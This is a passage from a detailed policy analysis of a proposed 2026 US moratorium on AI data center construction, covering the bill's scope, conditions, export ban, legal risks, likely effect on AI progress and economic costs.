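| 12 MW, trains large AI models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 40 MW, hosts websites | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25 MW, scientific computer | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 300 MW AI campus, half built | Planned | Yes | Yes | Yes, work must stop |

The 12 MW site is well under the power threshold, but the Act would still cover it if it trains large models. It could power up to about 6,600 GPUs in standard Nvidia racks. The owner could keep using the computers already there but couldn't add more. If the site were still only planned, its developer might argue that nobody yet "used" it for AI. A court would probably reject that argument, because it would exempt every new AI site below 20 MW, but the drafters could have ruled the argument out by adding "or intended for use".

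The 40 MW web-hosting site is exempt because it has low-power racks, cools them with air and doesn't run AI at scale. On a literal reading, the whole site would come under the moratorium if it had just one rack wired for 20 kilowatts or a tenant running AI models at scale.

The moratorium would apply to a 25 MW scientific computer that runs no AI, such as one used for weather forecasting, because it is over 20 MW and has liquid cooling. The bill has no exemption for universities or government laboratories.

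Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, criticizes this breadth in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Ordinary cloud data centers also use dense racks, and AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. That is a fair objection, but regulating hardware is practical because an inspector can measure a site's power supply and see its cooling pipes far more easily than find out what software its customers are running. A test based only on use would be narrower but easier to evade.

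The phrase "at scale" is harder to defend because the bill doesn't define it. A hospital that runs a diagnostic model for thousands of patients might be operating AI at scale, and so might a start-up with 500 GPUs. The bill doesn't direct any agency to settle this by regulation, so companies might have to wait for a court to decide. A minimum number of chips or calculations would have been clearer, although it would need updating as the technology changed.

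"Otherwise connected sites" is also vague, because companies can link distant data centers by fiber-optic cable and train one model across them. The neighboring words, "contiguous" and "adjacent", suggest that the drafters meant physical connections, but the wording doesn't rule out a network.

### What would have to stop

Under the bill, construction or upgrading "may not commence or proceed" from the day of enactment. The word "proceed" means work on half-built campuses would also have to stop. The bill makes no exception for developers that already have permits, signed contracts or a nearly finished building, and it allows no time to wind down. It doesn't mention work to make an unfinished site safe, such as closing a roof.

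Any buildings already operating on the campus could stay open. The developer would still have to pay for the delay unless another party was obligated to. Troutman lists idle workers, equipment storage, and longer insurance coverage among the likely costs, and advises companies to check how their contracts divide them.

The bill's official title mentions only "the construction of new data centers", and the heading of section 3 is similar, but the operative text covers "new or existing" ones. Courts sometimes use a title to interpret an unclear law but don't let it override clear wording, so the halt on upgrades would almost certainly stand.

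The ban on upgrading makes the moratorium much stricter than its title suggests. Otherwise, a company could increase its compute without putting up a building by swapping its old chips for more efficient ones. The bill probably prevents this, since its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading" either. Replacing a broken chip with an identical one sounds like a repair, and replacing thousands of working chips with a newer model sounds like an upgrade, but many cases fall in between.

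The rule could also block improvements that environmental groups would like. An owner who wanted to install cooling that uses less water, or replace diesel generators with batteries, might have to wait until the moratorium ends.

### The conditions for ending the moratorium

Congress would have to enact "1 or more laws" to ensure all of the following:

1. The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and don't threaten working families' health and well-being, privacy and civil rights, or the future of humanity.
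2. Policies are in place to prevent job displacement due to AI.
3. The American people share in the wealth that AI companies generate.
4. Data centers built or upgraded after the moratorium don't increase consumers' electricity or utility bills.
5. Those data centers don't worsen the threat of climate change or harm the environment.
6. Communities that a data center would affect have the power to approve or reject it.
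7. No government subsidizes its construction, upgrading or operation.
8. It creates union jobs with strong labor standards, including prevailing wages, registered apprenticeships and project labor agreements.

The conditions on jobs and wealth are part of a broader requirement that the economic gains of AI and robotics benefit workers, "not just the wealthy owners of Big Tech companies". Even if Congress met all eight conditions, the moratorium would continue unless one of the new laws expressly ended it.

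The bill joins its requirements with "and", so the "1 or more laws" needed to end the pause must together meet all of them. Congress could put everything into one large law or spread it over several, but banning subsidies alone, for example, wouldn't be enough. *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, which defends the bill, misreads the phrase "1 or more laws" and argues that any one of eight kinds of law would end the pause, which would make the bill a modest request.

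Congress could meet the condition on prevailing wages fairly easily, since federal law already requires them on many public projects. Approval before release would be much harder. "Safe and effective" is the Food and Drug Administration's standard for new drugs, and no federal agency applies an equivalent standard to AI. The bill also doesn't define "artificial intelligence products", which could include a spam filter as well as an advanced chatbot.

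To meet the condition on jobs, Congress would have to put policies in place "to prevent job displacement", but the bill doesn't specify how much displacement those policies would have to prevent. A strict reading might require a ban on replacing workers with AI, while a looser one might accept retraining or a tax on automation.

Sanders has since proposed one way to share the wealth. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public a stake in major AI companies through a federal investment fund. He estimates the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and would pay every American $1,000. Paying about 340 million people would cost $340 billion, or roughly 5 percent of the fund. The moratorium bill doesn't require this plan, and Congress could choose a tax instead.

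The condition on electricity bills is stricter than a rule that data centers pay their own costs, because their demand can still raise auction prices in regions like PJM. To meet the condition there, a new data center might have to bring its own power supply, and the climate condition could then rule out gas. New clean generation and storage could meet both conditions, but would probably be slower or more expensive.

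It is also unclear which communities a data center "would affect". The town where it stands would obviously count, but neighboring towns may share its water supply, and it may affect prices for customers throughout PJM. Congress would have to decide who votes and what happens if the communities disagree.

The ban on subsidies would disrupt many existing arrangements. Troutman reports that 38 states offer tax incentives for data centers and that 28 of them are considering bills to end or reduce the benefits. Virginia, for example, exempts qualifying operators from sales tax on computer equipment. The moratorium bill doesn't specify whether a tax exemption is a "government subsidy", but the sponsors probably meant to include exemptions, since they are the most common kind of support.

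### Reports, inspections and the missing penalty

The Energy Department would have to publish a report on AI data centers every three months. For each site, it would cover:

- water and energy use, and infrastructure needs
- greenhouse gas emissions and air quality at the site's boundary
- wastewater, heat, cooling chemicals and noise
- wages, benefits, and the number of temporary and permanent jobs
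- the "financial vehicles" involved in running the site
- agreements about land, utilities or government bodies
- a certification that the site has not used federal, state or local subsidies

This would fill some of the gaps in the evidence on power bills and water, particularly by revealing utility contracts that outsiders often can't see now. Companies would probably object that the contracts contain trade secrets, and the bill doesn't address that problem.

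The certification requirement is badly drafted. It applies to every AI data center, but many have received tax breaks and couldn't truthfully certify that they hadn't. A requirement to list each site's subsidies would have produced more useful information.

*Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill* points out that Congress could adopt the reporting rules without the pause. That seems right, and the rules may be the easiest part of the bill to turn into a compromise. Better figures would be useful whether or not Congress paused construction.

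To check compliance with the reporting rules and the moratorium, the energy secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites, and make future permits conditional on obeying the law. But the bill sets no fine or other penalty for building during the moratorium.

The threat to withhold permits is fairly weak. State and local governments issue most of the permits a data center needs, and the bill doesn't explain how the energy secretary would control those permits. Losing a future permit also matters little to a company that the moratorium already bars from building, though it might matter if the company expected the moratorium to end soon.

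Companies still couldn't simply ignore the law. The Justice Department would probably ask a court to stop an illegal project, and a company that defied the court's order could face penalties for contempt. Banks and insurers would also be reluctant to support construction that Congress had prohibited. A large campus takes many months to build in plain view, so building one illegally would be difficult. A company that quietly installed newer chips in an existing building would be much harder to catch, and a stated fine would matter more in that case.

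### The export ban

Section 4 addresses what would happen if other countries kept building during an American pause, which Sanders hadn't explained in February. It would require the commerce secretary to block exports of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, to any country without laws "comparable" to those required for ending the moratorium. Sanders's office presented this as a way to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build dangerous AI.

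The ban would cover semiconductors and products that contain them, including computers, networking equipment and data storage. It would also apply when someone shipped the hardware from one foreign country to another, or transferred it to a new user within the same country. The bill doesn't limit the ban to advanced or US-origin products, although the sponsors' summary describes it as a ban on "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware". It would cover an ordinary network switch if the buyer meant to use it in an AI data center.

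Existing export controls let the government treat allies and rivals differently. Section 4 bases export decisions on a country's laws, so Japan and the United Kingdom would face the same test as China. A country would presumably need its own versions of product approval, shared wealth, limits on subsidies and the other conditions. No country seems to have them all, so the ban would probably cover nearly the whole world at first.

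The comparison is also awkward because the commerce secretary would have to judge foreign laws against American laws that Congress hadn't written yet, and the bill provides no procedure for doing so. A foreign government could read the eight conditions, but it couldn't know how strict the US laws would be.

Congress could end the moratorium and still leave the export ban in force. The provision for ending the moratorium refers only to the halt on building, while the ban applies "on and after" the day the bill becomes law. Unless Congress also changed section 4, American companies might be able to build data centers at home again but still not be able to sell AI hardware to most of the world.

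The bill also has a simpler drafting error. Its definition of an AI data center applies only "in this section", meaning section 3, but section 4 uses the term without defining it. The commerce secretary would probably use section 3's definition, but an exporter could argue that the 20 MW test doesn't apply abroad. Congress could fix this by changing "section" to "Act".

Purser objects to the ban's purpose as well as its wording. Many of the conditions have little to do with AI safety, and Purser thinks the United States shouldn't use its influence over chips to press American labor and environmental priorities on other countries. A government might well agree to test advanced models for dangerous abilities but refuse to adopt American-style rules on union labor. It could more realistically comply if the ban were tied to a short list of safety rules.

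### Why the moratorium has no end date

The moratorium would last until Congress passed a new law, rather than for a fixed period, such as a year, as many do. Passing one could take much longer than the moratorium's supporters expect, because a law needs a majority in both chambers, usually 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

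The eight conditions wouldn't bind a later Congress, however, which could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of them. Their force is political, because companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, but under the bill they would have to stop, and anyone who wanted construction to resume would need to win votes in Congress. That could give AI companies a strong reason to accept regulation, though they might also lobby for repeal.

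Supporters want the moratorium's end tied to conditions rather than a date because they don't want construction to restart before the protections exist. Rep. André Carson of Indiana wants a pause "until we can guarantee common sense protections" (Office of Rep. André Carson, *Carson Introduces Data Center Moratorium Bill*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez argues that AI has already done harm because Congress failed to regulate it. If she is right, a pause that expired after a year without new laws would leave that problem unsolved.

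Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch goes further, telling Noor in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that it remains undecided "if – not how" the industry can operate in a way that protects people. On that view, setting a fixed end date would mean assuming that it can. His position helps explain why opponents think the moratorium could become a permanent ban.

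The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites the Sanders bill as a strong example, but it recommends a "time-bound" moratorium and a clause to protect stricter state and local rules from federal preemption. The bill has neither a time limit nor such a clause. A state could presumably keep its own moratorium during the federal halt, but whether it could do so afterward would depend on the laws Congress passed to end the halt.

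The sponsors included so many conditions because they don't think one reform would be enough. When a reporter asked why companies shouldn't simply supply their own energy, Ocasio-Cortez replied that this would solve only part of the problem, because people could still lose their jobs or become dependent on chatbots.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, thinks the sponsors chose the moratorium first and looked for reasons later. Omaar writes in *The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up* (2026) that a serious safety bill would focus on testing models and making companies more transparent, while a bill about electricity prices would change how markets work and how utilities divide their costs. Purser similarly calls the conditions a "progressive policy grab bag" and warns that combining so many problems makes Congress less likely to solve any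 of them.

More direct remedies do exist for most of these problems. The moratorium still has a point, because its supporters see it as a way to force Congress to pass those remedies. But its long list of conditions weakens it as a bargaining tool. A senator who supports safety testing but opposes project labor agreements would have to accept both or vote to abandon the bill's conditions. A shorter list would be easier to satisfy and would make the purpose of the pause clearer.

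### Could developers challenge it in court?

Developers have already sued over local moratoriums, and law firms have published lists of possible legal arguments against them. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* lists interstate commerce, interference with contracts, free speech, equal protection and the taking of private property, among others. These arguments mainly concern moratoriums imposed by states and towns, and several would be of little use against an act of Congress.

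The Constitution's Contracts Clause restricts only the states. The rule against burdening interstate commerce also restricts states rather than Congress, which has the power to regulate that commerce. Vorys' *As Governments Move to Pause Data Center Development* notes that data centers often serve customers across state lines and rely on regional power networks. These facts may help a developer challenge a local moratorium, but they would help the federal government show that Congress had the authority to impose a national one.

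The bill looks hard to challenge on equal protection grounds because courts usually uphold economic regulation if the government has a rational reason for it, and concerns about electricity and safety would probably be enough. A free speech claim also looks difficult because the bill restricts construction regardless of what a model might produce.

The most serious challenge would probably be that the moratorium takes property without compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes, and a regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In a 2002 case about Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court ruled that building moratoriums lasting 32 months were not automatically a taking. Courts consider the length of the restriction, its economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

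Under those factors, the owner of the half-built campus would have a better claim than a company that had only bought farmland, which could still sell the land or use it for something else. The owner's claim would be stronger still if it had permits and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a building that would be hard to repurpose. In many states, a permit combined with substantial spending gives a developer a "vested right" to finish. Congress could override that state protection, but the permit and spending would still help the company show that it had reasonably expected to build.

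The lack of an end date would also help developers. Vorys thinks a takings claim may be stronger when a moratorium acts as a prohibition rather than a short planning tool. The government would reply that Congress could lift the halt at any time, but that argument would become less convincing each year the halt continued.

A successful takings claim would normally lead to compensation, and the moratorium could stay in force. The government's risk is therefore mainly the cost, which could be large if many half-built projects qualified. Congress could reduce that cost by exempting projects already under construction, but developers would then have a reason to break ground before the bill passed, and the pause would take longer to affect AI.

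### The House companion

Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium with Sanders in March but didn't introduce the companion bill until 24 June. The House's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), H.R. 9442, went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees. WilmerHale describes the two bills as identical, so the House version has the same undefined terms and error in its export section.

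According to the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it had nine original cosponsors, all Democrats:

- André Carson of Indiana
- Steve Cohen of Tennessee
- Jesús "Chuy" García of Illinois
- Dan Goldman of New York
- Adelita Grijalva of Arizona
- Jim McGovern of Massachusetts
- Terri Sewell of Alabama
- Rashida Tlaib of Michigan
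- Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey

Five more Democrats had joined by the end of August, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and in November some House Democrats were still urging Congress to pass the bill.

While Sanders warned about human survival, some cosponsors emphasized more immediate problems. Carson talked about the cost of living and said data centers could both create good union jobs and eliminate jobs. *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction* (2026), from Sewell's office, mentioned the demand for water in her Alabama district. Ocasio-Cortez's June press release softened one of the conditions. In March, the sponsors had described AI products that threaten "the future of humanity", but her release referred to "long-term economic and social stability". The text of the House bill kept the original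 phrase.

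## Spring to autumn 2026: the dispute over whether a pause would slow AI and what it would cost

When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced their bill in March 2026, Sanders's office called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". A halt on construction can't pause development, because existing data centers would keep running and developers would keep improving their software. Sanders had made a more modest claim at Stanford, saying that a moratorium would "slow down the revolution", according to Gambino. Whether it would slow AI, and by how much, depends on how much of AI's progress comes from new hardware.

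### How much progress comes from new computers

Researchers combine hardware and software in a measure called effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. If a company doubles its chips and finds a training method that needs half as many calculations for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates, partly from chip sales, that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the year to November 2026. Efficiency is harder to measure. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Their estimates of the halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months. The study also predates most reasoning models, which work through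 a problem at length before answering, so the current rate could well be different.

With the middle estimate, the sum looks like this:

- Hardware and software both growing: 2.6 × 2.8 = about 7.3-fold a year
- No new hardware: 1 × 2.8 = 2.8-fold a year

A developer that relied entirely on US data centers would still make progress, but it would need almost two years to make the gain it now makes in one. The answer changes with the efficiency estimate:

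| Efficiency growth per year | Effective compute with new hardware | Effective compute without it | Time needed to match one year of current growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 4.7-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.6 years |
| 2.8-fold | 7.3-fold | 2.8-fold | 1.9 years |
| 5.3-fold | 13.8-fold | 5.3-fold | 1.6 years |

So a halt that worked as intended might cut the pace roughly in half. Sanders's word "slow" describes that result much better than his office's word "pause".

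The real slowdown could be larger, because efficiency research uses compute too. Companies test new methods by training models with them, and they use many times more compute on these experiments than on the final training run. With a fixed supply of chips, research teams would have to run fewer or smaller tests. Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most of the efficiency gains it could explain up to 2023 to the switch to the transformer, a model design whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If future discoveries are similar, freezing the hardware would also shrink the software gains. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", although it also counts algorithms and data as important.

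Companies could offset some of the effect of a pause by moving chips from inference to training and research. If inference takes 80 percent of a company's compute, and training and research take the rest, moving half of the inference chips would triple the supply for training and research, from 20 percent to 60. The company would have to turn away paying customers, but for a year or so it could keep building more powerful models as fast as it would have without a pause. Fewer businesses could use AI at scale, which would help with Sanders's worry about jobs but not with his worry that people could lose control of AI.

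Some of the delay might also be temporary, so a two-year moratorium wouldn't necessarily leave AI a full year behind for good. When it ended, developers would have better software than when it began, and they could order the newest chips. They probably couldn't catch up at once, because they would still have to wait for turbines and grid connections.

### Why 13-fold cheaper AI isn't 13-fold better AI

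Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. That figure doesn't measure efficiency in the same sense as the 2.8 figure. Using it in place of 2.8 would make a hardware freeze look almost pointless, since software alone would supply nearly three quarters of the current pace.

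Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

This is the price of something a model could already do. Frontier progress means doing something no model could do before, and the first model to do it is usually expensive. Developers then train smaller models to imitate it, and competitors cut their prices. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year when the score is new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability. When that premium disappears, customers pay less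 even though no model has become more capable.

Better chips account for part of the price decline too, and the moratorium would keep those chips out of American data centers. The rate also depends on the test. Roodman and Bye found declines of 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of math problems and only about 3-fold on another. Using any of these figures in the effective compute calculation would be a mistake.

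To automate a job such as bookkeeping, an employer needs a model that is good enough and cheap enough, which may be a model from last year. During a moratorium, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper, though more slowly, and would spread beyond data centers. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. The bill doesn't cover home computers, so a year after it passed, they would probably be able to do much of what AI could do on the day it passed.

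A freeze would limit AI agents more. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, mostly because of new hardware. That is much faster than the growth in raw computing power, because the estimate also counts memory and the connections between chips. If it is agents that replace office workers, a halt on data centers would slow job losses more than the effective compute figures suggest.

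### Could companies build somewhere else?

All of this assumes that American companies couldn't get new compute in other countries, whereas most opponents assume they could. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Democratic Sen. John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed, writing, "I refuse to help hand the lead in AI to China" (Daly (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and AOC launch bill to ban new data-center construction*).

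During a pause, American companies could build their next data centers in Canada or the Persian Gulf, in which case AI would develop at about the same speed and the United States would lose the investment. Companies in China could also catch up while American ones waited. The bill's export ban mainly addresses the first problem.

Without that ban, many companies would have good reason to leave. A one-gigawatt AI data center requires about $38 billion up front, and servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning one, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Companies can install servers wherever there is power. They also don't need to be near their customers to train a model, as they might to host video calls or games.

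The ban would keep AI hardware out of any country that lacked laws comparable to the American ones, which at first means almost all of them. If it worked, it would turn a national halt into something close to a worldwide one. Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent. Suppose the US share stopped growing and everyone else somehow kept up the 2.6-fold rate:

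- 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2.6 = 1.4

World capacity would then grow by 40 percent in the first year instead of 160 percent. Growth abroad would be even slower with the ban in force.

But factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, so the United States would need help from the Taiwanese and Dutch governments. Both have helped restrict sales to China, but this time they would also have to restrict their own industries and most of their other customers, in support of American rules on wages and subsidies. It is hard to see why they would agree. The sponsors' answer on relocation therefore depends on the export ban, which looks like the part of the bill least likely to survive. Without a working ban, a moratorium would send a lot of construction abroad.

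### What happened around Amsterdam and Dublin

Earlier pauses in Europe give some idea of how developers respond, although both were much weaker than the Sanders bill.

In July 2019, Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers, which were taking up land and grid capacity. The halt lasted about a year. Amsterdam then let the industry grow again in selected areas, up to 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly 670 megawatts) by 2030, and set stricter efficiency rules. Like Singapore, the city had used the halt to write a policy. That policy was small and specific, and one city council could pass it alone, unlike the eight conditions in the Sanders bill.

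Dublin's pause on new data centers arose from concerns about electricity supply. In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether a proposed data center was in an area short of electricity, and the grid operator, EirGrid, made clear it expected to accept no new ones around Dublin until 2028. In December 2025, the regulator adopted rules requiring new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand.

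Even so, data centers' share of Ireland's metered electricity use rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Developers with connection agreements kept building, and operators filled sites that had been partly empty. A pause that exempts existing commitments can take years to have much effect. The Sanders bill would stop half-built projects and upgrades, so it should work faster but cost their owners much more.

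Evidence on relocation is weaker than either side tends to assume. Newer data center markets such as Madrid and Milan grew quickly in these years, which is consistent with developers moving there. But demand was rising across Europe, so some of that growth would have happened anyway, and there is no way to tell which new buildings in Madrid would otherwise have been built in Dublin.

The pauses in Dublin and Amsterdam differ from a US moratorium in two ways, with opposite implications for how easily developers could relocate. Most of the business there was ordinary cloud data centers, which often need to be close to users, so an AI training site should be easier to move. But nothing stopped a developer there from shipping its servers to another European country. The two pauses are good evidence that a local halt has limited reach, but they don't show what would happen if the country with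 most of the world's AI compute stopped building and also tried to stop hardware exports.

### How far behind China is

Export controls already keep the best American chips out of China, so the bill's ban would change less there than in Europe or the Gulf. China can also make its own chips. Whether a moratorium would let China take the lead depends on how far behind it is, how quickly it can grow, and how long the moratorium lasts.

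China is a long way behind in chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest AI data centers in China. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings to estimate how much heat the equipment could give off, and from that its power use. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the campus had computing power equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 percent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

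The 90 percent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites examined closely, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei's main AI chip does about three quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips do about two and a half times as much.

The gap in manufacturing is wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) project that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up while export controls limit its access to the tools it needs. But China has access to more compute than Huawei produces, because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and can rent computers abroad.

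Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap with the United States. American developers have the chips but often wait years for power, while Chinese developers have the power but are short of chips. A moratorium would take away the Americans' advantage in chips by leaving them nowhere to install new ones.

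Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, the Chinese site. By a rough calculation, if Colossus 2 stopped growing and Horinger grew 2.6-fold a year, Horinger would catch up in a little under three years. It would probably take longer, because China may not be able to make enough chips to sustain that rate. A one-year halt therefore wouldn't give China the lead in hardware, but an open-ended one like that in the Sanders bill eventually could.

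However, Chinese companies could take the lead in AI models despite having less compute if their software were good enough. The small gap between frontier models and those that run on a home computer suggests that followers don't need the biggest data centers to stay close. Sanders replies that the United States shouldn't try to win this race. That position makes sense if he is right about the danger and if China would agree to slow down too. The bill offers China access to American chips as a reward for passing similar laws, but the Chinese government has spent years trying to do without them.

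### Did Sanders admit a recession would follow?

In November 2026, on the podcast "The Diary of a CEO", someone asked Sanders whether he knew that stopping all AI data centers "tomorrow" would put the US economy into "an immediate recession". *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him as replying, "Maybe they should have thought about that," before putting "massive amounts of money" into a technology whose own leaders say "they don't know where it's going". Sanders said he was "more than aware" that AI significantly affects the American economy today, and added, "Reap what you sow."

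According to the full headline of Tangermann's article, Sanders wanted to stop data centers "Even If It Causes a Brutal Recession", and according to the text, he described a recession as close to inevitable. The conservative site *Townhall* ran the story under the headline *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession* (Bolt, 2026).

He didn't say that in the words either headline relies on. He agreed that AI has a large effect on the economy and blamed the companies for the risk they had taken. He neither predicted a recession nor denied that one would happen. The phrase "his point" also suggests he was answering a third person's claim. Still, he had a chance to dispute the claim and didn't, and "reap what you sow" doesn't offer much to an electrician who would be out of work.

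The claim was vague because stopping "all AI data centers" could mean switching off existing ones, which would be far more disruptive than the moratorium. Economists have estimated the effects of a halt on building, but their estimates differ.

### Why estimates of the boom's size differ so much

The belief that data centers are holding up the economy goes back to 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that without investment in data centers and information technology, the economy would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1 percent in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, has said, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers."

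Furman's 2025 figure came from taking one category of spending out of the total. It doesn't measure what would have happened if companies hadn't spent the money, because interest rates would have been lower and some of the workers would have built other things. Statisticians also subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so if a company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion and GDP stays the same.

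Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, tried to answer the harder question with the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy, a set of 284 equations. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centers and their equipment had followed its trend from 2015 to 2022. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was above trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. He assumed that companies imported 75 percent of it, including about 90 percent of the computers but only 10 percent of the construction:

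- 1.3 percent × 25 percent = about 0.3 percent of GDP

That is close to his full result, which also includes knock-on effects and the Fed's response. Furman finds that the AI stock boom matters more than the buildout because people who feel richer spend more. The buildout alone lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. With the stock boom included, GDP was about 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage point lower. In an economy of roughly $33 trillion, 0.6 percent is about $200 billion a year, or $600 per person.

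A larger estimate from Federal Reserve economists is closer to Furman's result than it looks. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reported that they estimated AI spending added 0.73 percentage point to growth in the first quarter, when the economy grew at a rate of 2.1 percent. These rates are annualized, so one quarter of growth at 0.73 percent raises the level of GDP by only 0.18 percent. Their definition of AI spending also includes software and power infrastructure, which Furman's leaves out.

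If the boom ended and the AI stock gains vanished, growth in Furman's model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, a slowdown he calls "nothing resembling a recession". The University of Hawaiʻi's *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026) reports an October analysis that reached a similar conclusion. A year earlier, Adam Slater of Oxford Economics gave a gloomier forecast, telling Fortune (2025) that a slump in technology investment and stock prices could cut US growth to 0.8 percent in 2026, "flirting with recession".

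### Why a sudden stop could cost more

Furman models a reversal in which data center spending returns to its old trend. A moratorium under the bill would push much of that spending below the trend, because the bill covers upgrades and half-built sites. Total spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, nearly twice the amount Furman counts as the boom. If all of it stopped, the direct loss of American output would be about 0.6 percent of GDP, not counting the effects of any fall in stock prices. That is an upper limit, since the bill exempts some ordinary data centers.

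Debt adds a danger that a standard economic model may miss. Until recently, the big AI companies paid for nearly all their construction out of profits. Liberty Street Economics (2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York blog, dates the change to late 2025. A lender to a half-finished data center expects to be repaid from the rent it will earn once finished. If construction became illegal, the borrower might default, and lenders with many such loans might lend less to everyone else. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, doesn't expect AI financing to cause a financial crisis, "at least not yet". But in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, he considers what would happen if spending reversed, not if Congress forbade it.

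Stock prices could fall by more than the AI gains, too. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's launch. The export ban would hit chip companies especially hard, because they would lose most of their foreign customers as well as their American ones. Tangermann noted that the whole US stock market fell when Nvidia's shares plunged in 2026 after a scandal involving its chief executive.

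The cost of a pause would also rise the longer Congress waited. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* describes Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on the buildout between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6 percent of GDP a year on average. A halt in 2028 would therefore interrupt a much bigger industry than a halt in 2026. Supporters could fairly cite this as a reason to act soon.

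### Why it could cost less

Most of the money American companies spend on servers goes abroad. When a company cancels an order, much of the lost income is in Taiwan and other countries that make the servers, so those countries would bear a good part of the cost of a US moratorium without having a vote on it.

The boom has also squeezed the rest of the American economy. Furman found that spending on nonresidential construction, excluding data centers and power, fell 13 percent in a year after adjusting for costs, and factory construction fell 22 percent. High interest rates are part of the reason, and the AI boom is helping to keep them high. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that prices had climbed for data center inputs such as memory chips. After a halt, the Fed could cut rates, and some builders and suppliers would move to other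 projects, though this would take time because a factory can't be planned in a month.

A moratorium might even benefit owners of existing data centers. They would save hundreds of billions of dollars in construction, and their computers would become scarcer and more valuable. Cloud company shareholders could gain even if Nvidia's lost heavily, so AI stocks might not lose all their gains.

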